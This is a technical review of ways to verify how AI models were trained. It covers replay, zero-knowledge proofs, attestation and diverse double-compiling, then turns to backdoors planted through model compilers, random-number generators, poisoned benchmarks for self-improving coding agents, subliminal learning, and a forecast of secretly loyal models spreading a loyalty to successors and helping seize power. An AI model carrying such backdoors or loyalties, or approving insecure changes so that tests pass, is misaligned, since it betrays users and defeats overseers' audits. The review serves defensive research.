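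**Zero-knowledge proofs** would let a trainer prove that it followed the recipe without revealing the data or weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is harder for training than for a single answer because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system for proving neural network training, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier called VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a simplified version with 10 million parameters. At those rates, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would need 2.3 to 3.4 years for a model less than a hundredth of OPEN-1B's size.

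Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it trains only a small set of additional weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many weights are added, so proving 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it does not verify the base model's history.

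Liang and colleagues' protocol covers only the finished weights, not the training. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves what score the weights achieve. This resembles Harrow's signed result, except that the auditor never sees the weights and the trainer cannot adjust them to the questions. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Strictly, the proof applies to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers. Like any test, this one could miss a backdoor.

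**Hardware attestation** relies on a protected area of a chip. The chip computes a digest of the software it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer built in, so a remote verifier can see which program ran. Xia and colleagues describe AFTUNE, a 2026 system that combines attestation with sampled replay. Srivastava and colleagues note that protected execution slows training and that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

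The table compares these methods with a full replay:

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Largest model shown | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay, as for OPEN-1B | The weights follow from the declared data and code, if auditors cover every step | Training about 5 times slower, then the same work again | 1.6 billion parameters | The shared library and the auditors |
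| Sampled replay (Xia and colleagues) | The sampled steps followed the recipe | Depends on the sample | 14 billion for replay, 7 billion for an audit | An auditor who sees weights and data |
| Signed fingerprints (Liu and Sharma) | Cheating at many steps is unlikely | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion | Disguised code on the trainer's machine |
| Proof-of-learning | The checkpoints are roughly consistent | Gigabytes of storage per step | 117 million, as a storage estimate | That nobody exploits the tolerance, which researchers have done |
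| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Every step followed the recipe | 15 to 22 minutes per step | 10 million | The cryptography, and a correct encoding of the recipe |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The finished model gets this score | About 2 minutes | 13 billion | The same |
| Hardware attestation | This program ran on a genuine chip | Slower training | Unclear | The manufacturer, and the secrecy of every key |

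The smallest models still have the strongest guarantees. *OVIG* (2026) objects that exact replay is hard to use in optimised training and may force developers to change how they train. This objection was strong in 2024, and DeepSeek's kernels have since weakened it for replay on the developer's own machines, but OPEN-1B's slowdown shows that it still holds for replay on any machine.

### Who could rerun a frontier model

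OPEN-1B used about 32,000 GPU-hours, which a university could pay for. A hypothetical frontier model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 3,100 times as much computation, because computation grows roughly with the product of the two numbers. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost around $300 million with software as slow as Gensyn's, or $60 million at standard speed. Only other frontier developers, the largest cloud companies and some governments have enough machines, and they would have to take them away from other work.

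Getting permission for a rerun may be harder than paying for it. A rerun needs the training data, the code and every setting, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, and the organisations best able to do it are often the developer's competitors. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a client asking two rival training services to audit each other, which could work when the client owns the data. A frontier developer that trains for itself has little reason to agree to an audit unless a law or a large customer requires it. Even then, the scheme works only if the developer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

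A more realistic arrangement would bring the auditor to the data. The developer would seal its records and full checkpoints during training, and an auditor bound to secrecy would later choose segments and replay them inside the developer's data centre. If the developer's kernels are deterministic, replay on the same type of machine could match exactly without Gensyn's slowdown. Replaying 1% of the imaginary run would cost about $600,000. The auditor would see some of the data but couldn't take any of it away, and the public would have to trust the auditor's signature. A 1% sample could still miss a tampered segment.

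Cryptography could reduce how much the auditor sees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as whether it contains a particular book. Zero-knowledge sets can prove what a declared collection contains but not that the developer trained on it. ZkAudit would prove both, but its initial proof is far from practical at frontier scale.

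An auditor working inside the data centre would also depend on the developer's software, as do OPEN-1B's volunteers, because every replay uses RepOps, which is proprietary. If RepOps altered the weights, everyone who repeated the run with it would get the same altered result.

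## Diverse double-compiling and its counterpart in training

Compilers had this problem long before AI training did. A compiler turns source code into an executable, and programmers often write one in the language it compiles, so they need an executable of an older version to build a new one. If somebody has altered that executable, everyone who builds with it may get an altered result, however carefully they read the source.

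### Thompson's attack

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, introduces the attack with a harmless example. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character. When developers first add support for \v to a compiler, they must write the character's numeric code, 11, in the compiler's source. In the next version they can write \v instead, because the compiler executable they build with already translates it. The number 11 then appears nowhere in the source, and each new executable gets it from the previous one.

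A malicious change can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler so that its executable did two things its source did not show. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let Thompson log in as any user. When it compiled the compiler itself, it put both changes into the new executable. A user could read the source of both programs, find nothing wrong and rebuild them, and the secret password would still work. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

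In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler, a software-security researcher, credits Paul Karger and Roger Schell with first identifying the problem, in a security analysis of the operating system Multics. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the attack on colleagues but never released the altered compiler outside Bell Labs. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte at every rebuild. The colleagues noticed and experimented until the attack stopped working, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

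There is little evidence that anyone has used the full attack in earnest. Wheeler quotes one programmer's recollection of a former graduate student who had altered a compiler in this way. A simpler attack on build tools is better documented. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for making apps, added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one security company's estimate. The malicious code spread because developers downloaded the counterfeit, so using a genuine copy would have solved the problem.

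### Why rebuilding alone misses it

Suppose a popular compiler carries Thompson's change, and ten volunteers try to reproduce it from its published source. They all build with the published executable because the recorded build environment specifies it. That executable reinserts the hidden change each time, so all ten get a file identical to the published one.

Comparing their results doesn't help, because all ten machines have the same alteration.

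The volunteers could build the source with an unrelated compiler instead, but two honest compilers almost never produce the same executable from the same source, so they would learn nothing from a mismatch. They could also replace the suspect compiler with the other one, but then they would have to trust that one just as completely.

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer suggested a way out in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked the idea out in detail and gave the first public demonstration. The method needs four things:

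| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The published executable of the compiler under test |
| sA | The source that cA supposedly came from |
| sP | The source of the parent compiler, which supposedly built cA |
| cT | The executable of a second, unrelated compiler |

The tester compiles the parent's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the source of the compiler under test, and compares the output with the published executable:

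c1 = compile(sP, cT)

c2 = compile(sA, c1)

Test: c2 = cA

The file c1 will differ from the publisher's executable of the parent because a different compiler made it. But both files are translations of sP, so they should behave the same way. For example, if two C compilers each translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the executables will differ, but both will print 4. For a compiler, behaving the same way means producing the same executable from the same source, so c1 and the publisher's parent compiler should produce identical files from sA.

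In many cases a compiler is its own parent, so sP and sA are the same. With invented digests, an honest and an altered compiler would give these results:

| File | Honest compiler | Altered compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Published executable, cA | 6f1d | 9c02 |
| The source rebuilt with cA itself | 6f1d (match) | 9c02 (match) |
| The source built with the second compiler, c1 | 2b7e | 2b7e |
| The source built with c1, which gives c2 | 6f1d (match) | 6f1d (mismatch) |

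An ordinary rebuild matches in both columns. The double compilation gives 6f1d both times because it never runs the published executable, so a hidden change in that executable cannot copy itself into the output.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler later proved that the method works, using a program that generated the proof and another that checked it. The proof has two main parts. One shows that if c2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA specifies. The other shows that an honest compiler will pass the test under normal conditions. In simplified form, the assumptions are as follows:

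| Assumption | Needed for |
|---|---|
| The second compiler translates sP correctly | Both parts |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly | A match to prove that cA corresponds to sA |
| The tester has the genuine files, and the machines and the comparison program are honest | Both parts |
| The compiler described by sP gives the same output from sA every time, on every machine involved | An honest compiler to pass |
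| The publisher built cA in the stated way, with a parent that corresponds to sP | An honest compiler to pass |

A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, so it is a reason to investigate and not proof of an attack.

The second compiler, which Wheeler calls the "trusted" compiler, only has to compile sP correctly. It can otherwise be slow, full of bugs or even malicious. To pass the test, an attacker would have to put a change with the same effect into both compilers. That is hard to plan for, because the tester can choose the second compiler after the attack, write a new one in private, or repeat the test with several compilers.

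As with any reproducible build, a match ties the executable to its source but doesn't show that the source is benign. Someone still has to read the source, which is far easier than reading an executable. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not typically detect this.

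Each test also covers only one release. A malicious change added to the source of version 2 and removed in version 3 can remain in the executable of version 3 if the developers built it with version 2. A tester who checked only version 1 would miss it.

### Demonstrations and later uses

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. He first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files did not match at first, although nobody had tampered with anything. A bug made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself, and two unused bytes in a stored number depended on the contents of the machine's memory. After small corrections to tcc's source, the files were identical.

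The next two were Lisp compilers, one correct and one malicious. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source, so an ordinary rebuild would have passed both. Double compilation produced a file that matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a correct compiler has no reason to do.

The last test was of GCC's C compiler, with Intel's as the second compiler. It also failed at first, because GCC's build procedure reused an old copy of one library although its documentation said it rebuilt everything. Once the procedure was corrected, the files matched bit for bit. The test shows the method works on a large, widely used compiler, but it did not check the copies people were using. The Linux distribution Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate its own GCC, so the test used a copy built for the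 purpose.

Others have since applied the method:

- The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building a whole operating system, got identical files on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that the three systems share many components, which limits how much confidence it adds.
- Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, put a self-reproducing change into the compiler for the language Go and then detected it. With only two starting compilers, a mismatch doesn't reveal which of them is at fault. Skrimstad used three, so that the odd one out could be identified.
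- Christensen, in *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, automated the check as part of a software project's build process and released a checked version of tcc as a ready-made package.

### What would correspond to a second compiler in training

The training stack is all the software that turns a recipe into weights, including the framework, the GPU libraries and the compilers that built them. As with RepOps, the library behind OPEN-1B's replays, an alteration in Larkfield's stack would affect every replay that used it. An independent stack might serve as the second compiler. This is only an analogy, and the proof for compilers does not carry over to it:

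| In compiling | Rough counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Source code, sA | Data, training code, settings and seed |
| Published executable, cA | Published weights |
| Parent compiler | The training stack; sometimes also an earlier model that helped to make the data |
| Second compiler, cT | A stack that other people wrote independently |
| Bit-for-bit comparison | Comparison of losses, benchmark scores and behaviour |

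The analogy fails in the last row. Different compilers can lead to the same final file because the rules of the language determine what c1 must do with sA, whichever compiler made c1. A training recipe usually specifies which numbers to add but not the order in which to add them or when to round, so two uncompromised stacks can both follow the recipe and produce different weights.

A recipe could specify those details too. OPEN-1B's software already fixes the order of every sum, so different kinds of hardware produce identical results. If an independent developer wrote a second library that followed the same rules, an auditor could compare the weights bit for bit. This would come much closer to what the proof requires, but auditors of OPEN-1B currently have only Gensyn's library.

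Because a training stack is ordinary software, testers could also apply the original method to it. They would check the compiler that built the stack and then rebuild the stack from source, which would expose a change hidden in those executables. The method needs source code, so it would not cover the closed-source libraries that GPU makers supply.

### GPT-2 on an independent stack

*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (Tran and Dang, September 2026) reports how closely the results of two training stacks match in practice. Tran and Dang wrote a stack called numbat in the programming language Zig and used it to repeat a published training run of the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The original run used llm.c, a compact, well-documented training program by Andrej Karpathy. The new run processed 9.91 billion tokens on three consumer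 GPUs.

Before training, they loaded llm.c's weights into numbat and compared the two programs' calculations on one fixed batch of text. They set out to pass llm.c's own tolerance of 0.01 for such differences. During training, they compared numbat with a PyTorch version of llm.c running on the same machine. Loss in the table is the average error in predicting text the model was not trained on, except in the two fixed-batch rows:

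| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared training text, 200 million bytes | Identical |
| Intermediate values inside the model | Largest difference 0.0015 |
| Loss on the fixed batch | Difference 0.000007 |
| Gradients (the signals for changing the weights), 148 arrays | Largest difference 0.000024 |
| Loss on the fixed batch after ten training steps | Difference 0.00013 |
| Score of OpenAI's released GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test | 0.2955 with both scoring programs |
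| Loss at eight points up to step 2,000 | numbat lower by 0.041 to 0.108 |
| Loss at the end, step 18,865 | 3.2588, against a published 3.29 |
| HellaSwag score at the end | 0.3053, against a published 0.299 |

These results are close enough to show that an independent stack can reproduce a pretraining run to about the same quality, but not that the two stacks did the same thing. The PyTorch run on the same machine stopped at step 2,000, so Tran and Dang continued the comparison with another PyTorch run on different hardware. Numbat's loss was lower at all 25 points up to step 6,250, whereas random differences would probably have gone both ways.

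Tran and Dang think the most likely reason for the gap in loss is that numbat used 0.195% more text per step, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. By step 2,000, the extra text amounted to about four training steps. The loss was falling by roughly 0.0002 per step, so the extra text accounts for about 0.001 of the 0.045 gap between numbat and the longer PyTorch run at that point. The two PyTorch runs, on different hardware and with slightly different batches, were only 0.0035 apart.

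The difference between the stacks therefore had another cause. It could be harmless, such as different random starting weights, or it could be an undiscovered difference in the software. Running each stack several times with different seeds would help to tell which, but the study reports no such runs. It does report a second full numbat run through another programming interface, which finished at 3.2598, 0.001 from the first.

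The comparison with the published scores is also uncertain because the study gives two different names for its training text. The methods section lists FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, but the availability section lists FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value. If the run used the subset, its final loss is not directly comparable with llm.c's.

The stacks were not fully independent either, because both used the same NVIDIA routines for the largest matrix multiplications. These multiplications took about 70% of numbat's GPU time, and an alteration in the routines could have affected both stacks. Tran and Dang have not released numbat, so outsiders cannot yet use it to check anyone else's training.

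### Which faults the comparisons exposed

The same researchers had already used numbat in two other comparisons. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with numbat and once with PyTorch. After they fixed the faults they found, the two losses differed by an average of 0.134% over 42 measurements.

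The researchers found 17 faults in all. In the most damaging one, the software put the training text into a generic chat layout instead of the one the model expected. This changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of two arithmetic errors found alongside it. The researchers found four more faults only when they ran numbat from other programming languages, which manage memory differently.

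Only four of the 17 faults showed up as a difference in training loss. A loss curve can therefore miss many faults, though this is not very surprising here, since many of the other 13 affected memory, speed or reporting. The researchers reconstructed the list from their development records and did not reintroduce each fault to see which checks would catch it.

In the other comparison, *Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026) trained an image-recognition model from scratch and found ten places where its software had silently departed from the reference recipe. In one, a setting that keeps weights small was twice as strong as intended. In another, all three GPUs made the same random changes to their training images, which reduced the variety of the data. An early attempt scored about a fifth of the target for 43 passes through the data before anyone noticed. It never crashed, and the loss kept falling.

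All these faults were accidents, and most were in the new stack. Whenever numbat differed from the reference, Tran and Dang changed numbat to match. That is sensible when debugging new software, but someone looking for tampering in the reference would have to treat each difference as a possible fault on either side. Otherwise they might copy a malicious change into the program meant to expose it.

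Two stacks can also share a mistake without copying it. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that programs written independently to the same specification do not fail independently. This is less of a problem for double compilation, because two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing change by accident. In training, ordinary misunderstandings of the recipe also matter, and two teams can easily misread it in the same way.

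### Which stages allow an exact check

Some stages of making a model are more like compiling than training is. If the rules fix every byte of the output, independently written programs should agree exactly, and any difference needs an explanation:

| Stage | Possible check with independent software | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens and putting it in order | Exact | Identical tokens from numbat's program and llm.c's |
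| Generating random numbers from a seed | Exact, if both use the same algorithm | numbat's generator matches PyTorch's GPU generator bit for bit for one common type of random number |
| Converting weights to another file format | Exact, if the format fixes the rounding and layout | One exact repeat, but with the same conversion software |
| Quantization | Exact, if the rules fix the rounding and the search for scales | Exact repeats on two processor types, but with the same quantizer |
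| A few training steps from a saved checkpoint | Within a small tolerance | Losses 0.00013 apart after ten steps |
| A whole pretraining run | Statistical | Similar final loss and benchmark score |

Even an exact check requires agreement on which bytes to compare. The text files from numbat and llm.c contained identical tokens but differed in one header field, where numbat stores the vocabulary size and llm.c stores zero.

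Quantization is probably the best place to try the idea on published models. Liu and Tsai reproduced quantized files with llama.cpp, the program that had made them. If someone had altered that program's source, Liu and Tsai would have reproduced the alteration. A second quantizer, written independently from a full description of the method, could expose it. A smaller step would be to compile llama.cpp with two unrelated compilers. The executables would differ, but with the rounding fixed they should produce the same quantized file, so a change hidden in one of the compilers would show up as a mismatch.

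An auditor could restart a second stack from each of the developer's saved checkpoints and run it for a few training steps. Differences would have little time to grow, so the tolerance could be much tighter than for a whole run. A patient attacker could still try to keep every change within that tolerance.

Comparing whole runs can detect a fault that makes the model noticeably worse, but it is a poor test for a rare hidden behaviour. Suppose a change in the training stack raised the loss by 10 on one token in 100,000 and did not affect the rest. The average loss would rise by 0.0001, while the final losses of numbat and llm.c differed by about 0.03 with no known tampering. If the trigger never occurred in the test text, the average would not change at all.

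## Hidden changes that rebuilding would not reveal

Suppose an auditor repeats Larkfield's whole training run on two independent stacks and gets the published weights both times. Then nobody can have tampered with the model between the declared inputs and the weights. But repeating the training doesn't test the software that turns the weights into a running program. A rebuild also reproduces any harm in its inputs, as happens with quantized models.

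### A compiler between the weights and the user

Many companies use a model compiler to translate a trained model into machine code tuned to a particular chip. Models inside phone apps are usually compiled at least partly in advance.

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that someone who controls the compiler can add a backdoor after training has finished. They altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that the image and text models it compiled checked each input for a hidden pattern and, if they found it, replaced their answer with the attacker's. This worked every time the pattern was present, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

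The backdoor isn't in the weights, so their digest stays the same, replaying the training produces the same weights, and detectors that examine weights find nothing. Testing the compiled model is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since the text pattern that triggers it does not occur in Wikipedia. The paper also claims that a tester who knew the style of the trigger still could not search for it. This is convincing for images, where the trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, but the text trigger has only 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. A tester who knew the style could try them all in 80 minutes at 1,000 a second.

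In a compiled version of the language model BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines of machine code to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues consider it impractical to find by reading the code without knowing what to look for. They write that signing "can be only part of a larger defensive strategy", because a user who trusts the signer must also trust the signer's whole supply chain. Their post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, includes the order of the training data in that chain.

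Later work got a similar effect without altering the compiler. Compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time, which changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues found that the rounding differences were tiny in ordinary models and did not change the answer on any input they sampled. They then prepared models in which these differences decided whether a trigger worked.

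The experiments covered six image classifiers and three official compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger did about as well as chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on at least 96.6% of inputs in every combination. In one model prepared for a single compiler on a GPU, it worked 99.8% of the time in that setting but did no better than chance in the other five, so an auditor who compiled the model differently from the user would have missed it.

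Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. These triggers rely on inputs for which the model's top two answers are almost tied, so they are much weaker evidence of danger than the prepared models.

The two attacks call for different checks. The last two rows of the table assume that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input:

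| Check | Altered compiler | Prepared model, official compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights with the publisher's signed digest | Match | Match |
| Repeat the declared training | Match | Mismatch, if the publisher did not declare the preparation |
| Test the uncompiled model, even with the trigger | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Recompile with the same copy of the compiler | Match | Match |
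| Recompile with a clean copy of the compiler | Mismatch | Match |

Diverse double-compiling could help a tester obtain a clean compiler, but this would not help against the prepared model, because the official compiler does what its source code specifies. As with quantized copies, the tester has to examine the version people run.

### Random numbers

The random numbers used in training come from a generator, a program that computes a long sequence from the seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries produce these numbers.

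Practices vary widely. Keras uses the same fixed text as the default seed for every user, and PyTorch falls back on the computer's clock on 32-bit Windows. Only three of the 13 include any statistical tests of their random numbers, and PyTorch's tests cover a component that its machine-learning functions don't use.

The study mostly classifies attacks that other researchers had already described:

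| What the attacker manipulates | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Order of the training data | Lower accuracy, slower training or a backdoor |
| Random changes to training images | A backdoor |
| Starting weights | Lower accuracy or slower training |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training | Worse results for chosen classes |
| Noise used to certify that a model is robust | A false certificate |

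An exact replay uses the same seed and generator, so it would repeat a manipulated data order and produce matching weights. An independently written generator, such as numbat's, could expose a change in the original generator, but it would not show whether someone had chosen the seed maliciously.

Prabhu and colleagues note that Sigstore and in-toto can protect a framework's files from alteration but can't protect users from insecure code that the framework's own developers wrote. They propose RNGGuard, which finds the functions that use random numbers, replaces insecure calls, and can run statistical tests on the numbers during training. On a small image classifier, one pass through the data took 15 seconds normally, 22 with the replacements and 132 with the tests. RNGGuard caught a planted fault that drew the starting weights from the wrong distribution. But a manipulated sequence can have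 the right distribution, and Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that insecure generators can pass such tests.

RNGGuard could also make replay harder. If a program doesn't supply a generator, RNGGuard creates one with an unpredictable seed from the operating system, which the developer would have to save for an auditor. The developer could publish the seed afterwards for most training steps, but not for steps where random noise protects private data, because anyone with the seed could recompute the noise and remove it.

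### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some experimental coding agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, studying their results and changing their own tools or instructions. The underlying language model stays the same. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could make such agents later write insecure code on unrelated tasks.

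They used three published agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. The benchmark asked for code that fetches web pages, but its tests passed only if the code skipped the check of the website's certificate. Without that check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the site. After several rounds of self-improvement, each agent solved ten ordinary tasks three times, none of which required skipping the check:

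| Agent | Model | Runs | Solutions that skipped the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 60 |
| DGM, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 60 of 60 |
| DGM, with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 60 of 60 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 60 of 60 |

In eight further runs with a clean version of the benchmark, none of the 240 solutions skipped the check.

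The DGM resisted the attack until the researchers changed its prompt, which a real attacker could not have done. The original prompt asks for general improvements rather than task-specific ones, and in early trials the agent never built the kind of tool the attack needs. Even with the new prompt, the outcome depended on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent built tools that kept the certificate check on by default, although the same model failed in the other two agents.

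SICA's existing committee of three AI reviewers approved the unsafe instructions. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the first harmful change, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and rejected the next one. All the solutions after that were safe.

The researchers then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it go on improving itself with other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions still skipped the check:

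| Benchmark used afterwards | DGM, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One written to penalise this particular fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. SICA kept a milder form of it, and the DGM kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one. A defender therefore had to know what the fault was before using a new benchmark to remove it. These results come from single runs with Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model in late 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

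This attack only partly resembles Thompson's compiler attack. Thompson's change worked every time and reinserted itself, whereas here the attacker could not be sure of success and nothing reinserted the fault. The fault survived because an agent that skips the check still passes ordinary tests, so there was no pressure to remove it. It was also visible in the agent's own code or instructions, and Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security tools to find it easily.

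A rebuild would not reveal the contamination, because repeating the self-improvement with the same starting agent, model answers and benchmark would produce the same contaminated agent. A provenance record would accurately list the poisoned benchmark as an input.

### Training data written by other models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. A "student", which starts from the same base model, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often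 names the owl.

If Larkfield trained on such numbers, its signed record would give their correct digest, and an exact replay would produce a model with the same preference. A rerun with a new training seed would probably repeat the effect too, because the signal is in the data and the digest ensures that every rerun uses the same data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

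Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in OLMo.

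An auditor who read the lists would see nothing suspicious. Regenerating them might work better. If Larkfield declared that the teacher had no special instructions, an auditor with deterministic software could rerun the teacher without any, and the numbers would differ if there had been a hidden instruction. But if the preference was in the teacher's weights, the numbers would match.

How much this matters in practice depends on which models can influence each other. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang and colleagues found weaker exceptions. They compared students with control models that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

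| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually small without one. One of the outliers, a student with different starting weights and data order, gained 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its language got worse.

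Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities can include animal names even when the text does not. When the researchers removed the names from one of these tests, between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the effect remained in the larger model.

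Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. Feng and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, and one with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. But "artifact" is too strong, because they also found that a fully trained student can pick up the preference if it has far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed this in a small model.

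Nief and colleagues' evidence that a trained preference can depend on context is harder to dismiss. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in its training, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%. A tester who used the wrong prompt could easily have missed the preference.

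Passing on a complicated goal would be harder. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the ordinary method worked on one of four models and failed for the statement "AI is superior to humans", though the paper then develops a stronger method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer. Adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity also failed to induce these preferences, which suggests that transfer and the added signal work through the same mechanism. Transfer is imprecise too. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), traits related to the teacher's often increased more than the teacher's own trait did.

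### Hidden loyalties in successor models

The most serious version of this worry is a forecast rather than a finding. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels rough, Davidson considers a model with a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly works for a particular person or group. The argument runs as follows:

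1. An outside attacker, a dishonest employee or a misaligned AI system poisons a model's training data and gives the model a secret loyalty.
2. AI systems take over nearly all the work of AI research at the company.
3. The loyal model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share the loyalty.
4. Eventually all the company's most capable systems have it, and they help the attacker seize power.

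The loyalty might operate all the time or only after someone enters a password. Davidson thinks such attacks could be catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

The note proposes three defences, each of which corresponds to a kind of evidence that a signature can carry:

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely used model | Someone replacing the audited model with a loyal one | A loyalty already in the audited model |
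| Record all training data in a way that nobody can tamper with | Someone adding data in secret | Recorded data that look harmless |
| Audit the finished model's behaviour and internal activity | A loyalty that the tests can detect | A loyalty that needs an unknown password |

Forethought suspects in its note that frontier companies currently do only the audits reliably. If so, it expects an attacker to swap the model, which is easier than poisoning it. A signature check at loading could help prevent the swap. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have all three defences by the time the danger is real, partly because AI could speed up the engineering. Complete data records would also let an auditor replay the training. This would expose any data the loyal model had added without recording it, but not anything harmful it had put in the declared data.

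There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. According to the note, ordinary behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, and it reports no experiment in which one model passes a loyalty to the next. The subliminal-learning results don't supply that evidence, because they mostly concern simple preferences and the effect weakens when the student has a different base model from the teacher, as a successor trained from scratch would. Roesner and Kohno's agents did pass on a fault while their benchmark results looked clean, but the fault was a coding habit that anyone could find by reading the agents' files.

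The loyalty would also have to escape notice repeatedly. If each generation's audit had a 30% chance of finding it, and the audits were independent, it would survive five of them with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Davidson's argument is more plausible if the audits are not independent. A company may use the same methods every time, so a loyalty that escapes one audit may escape them all. The loyal model might also help run the audits.

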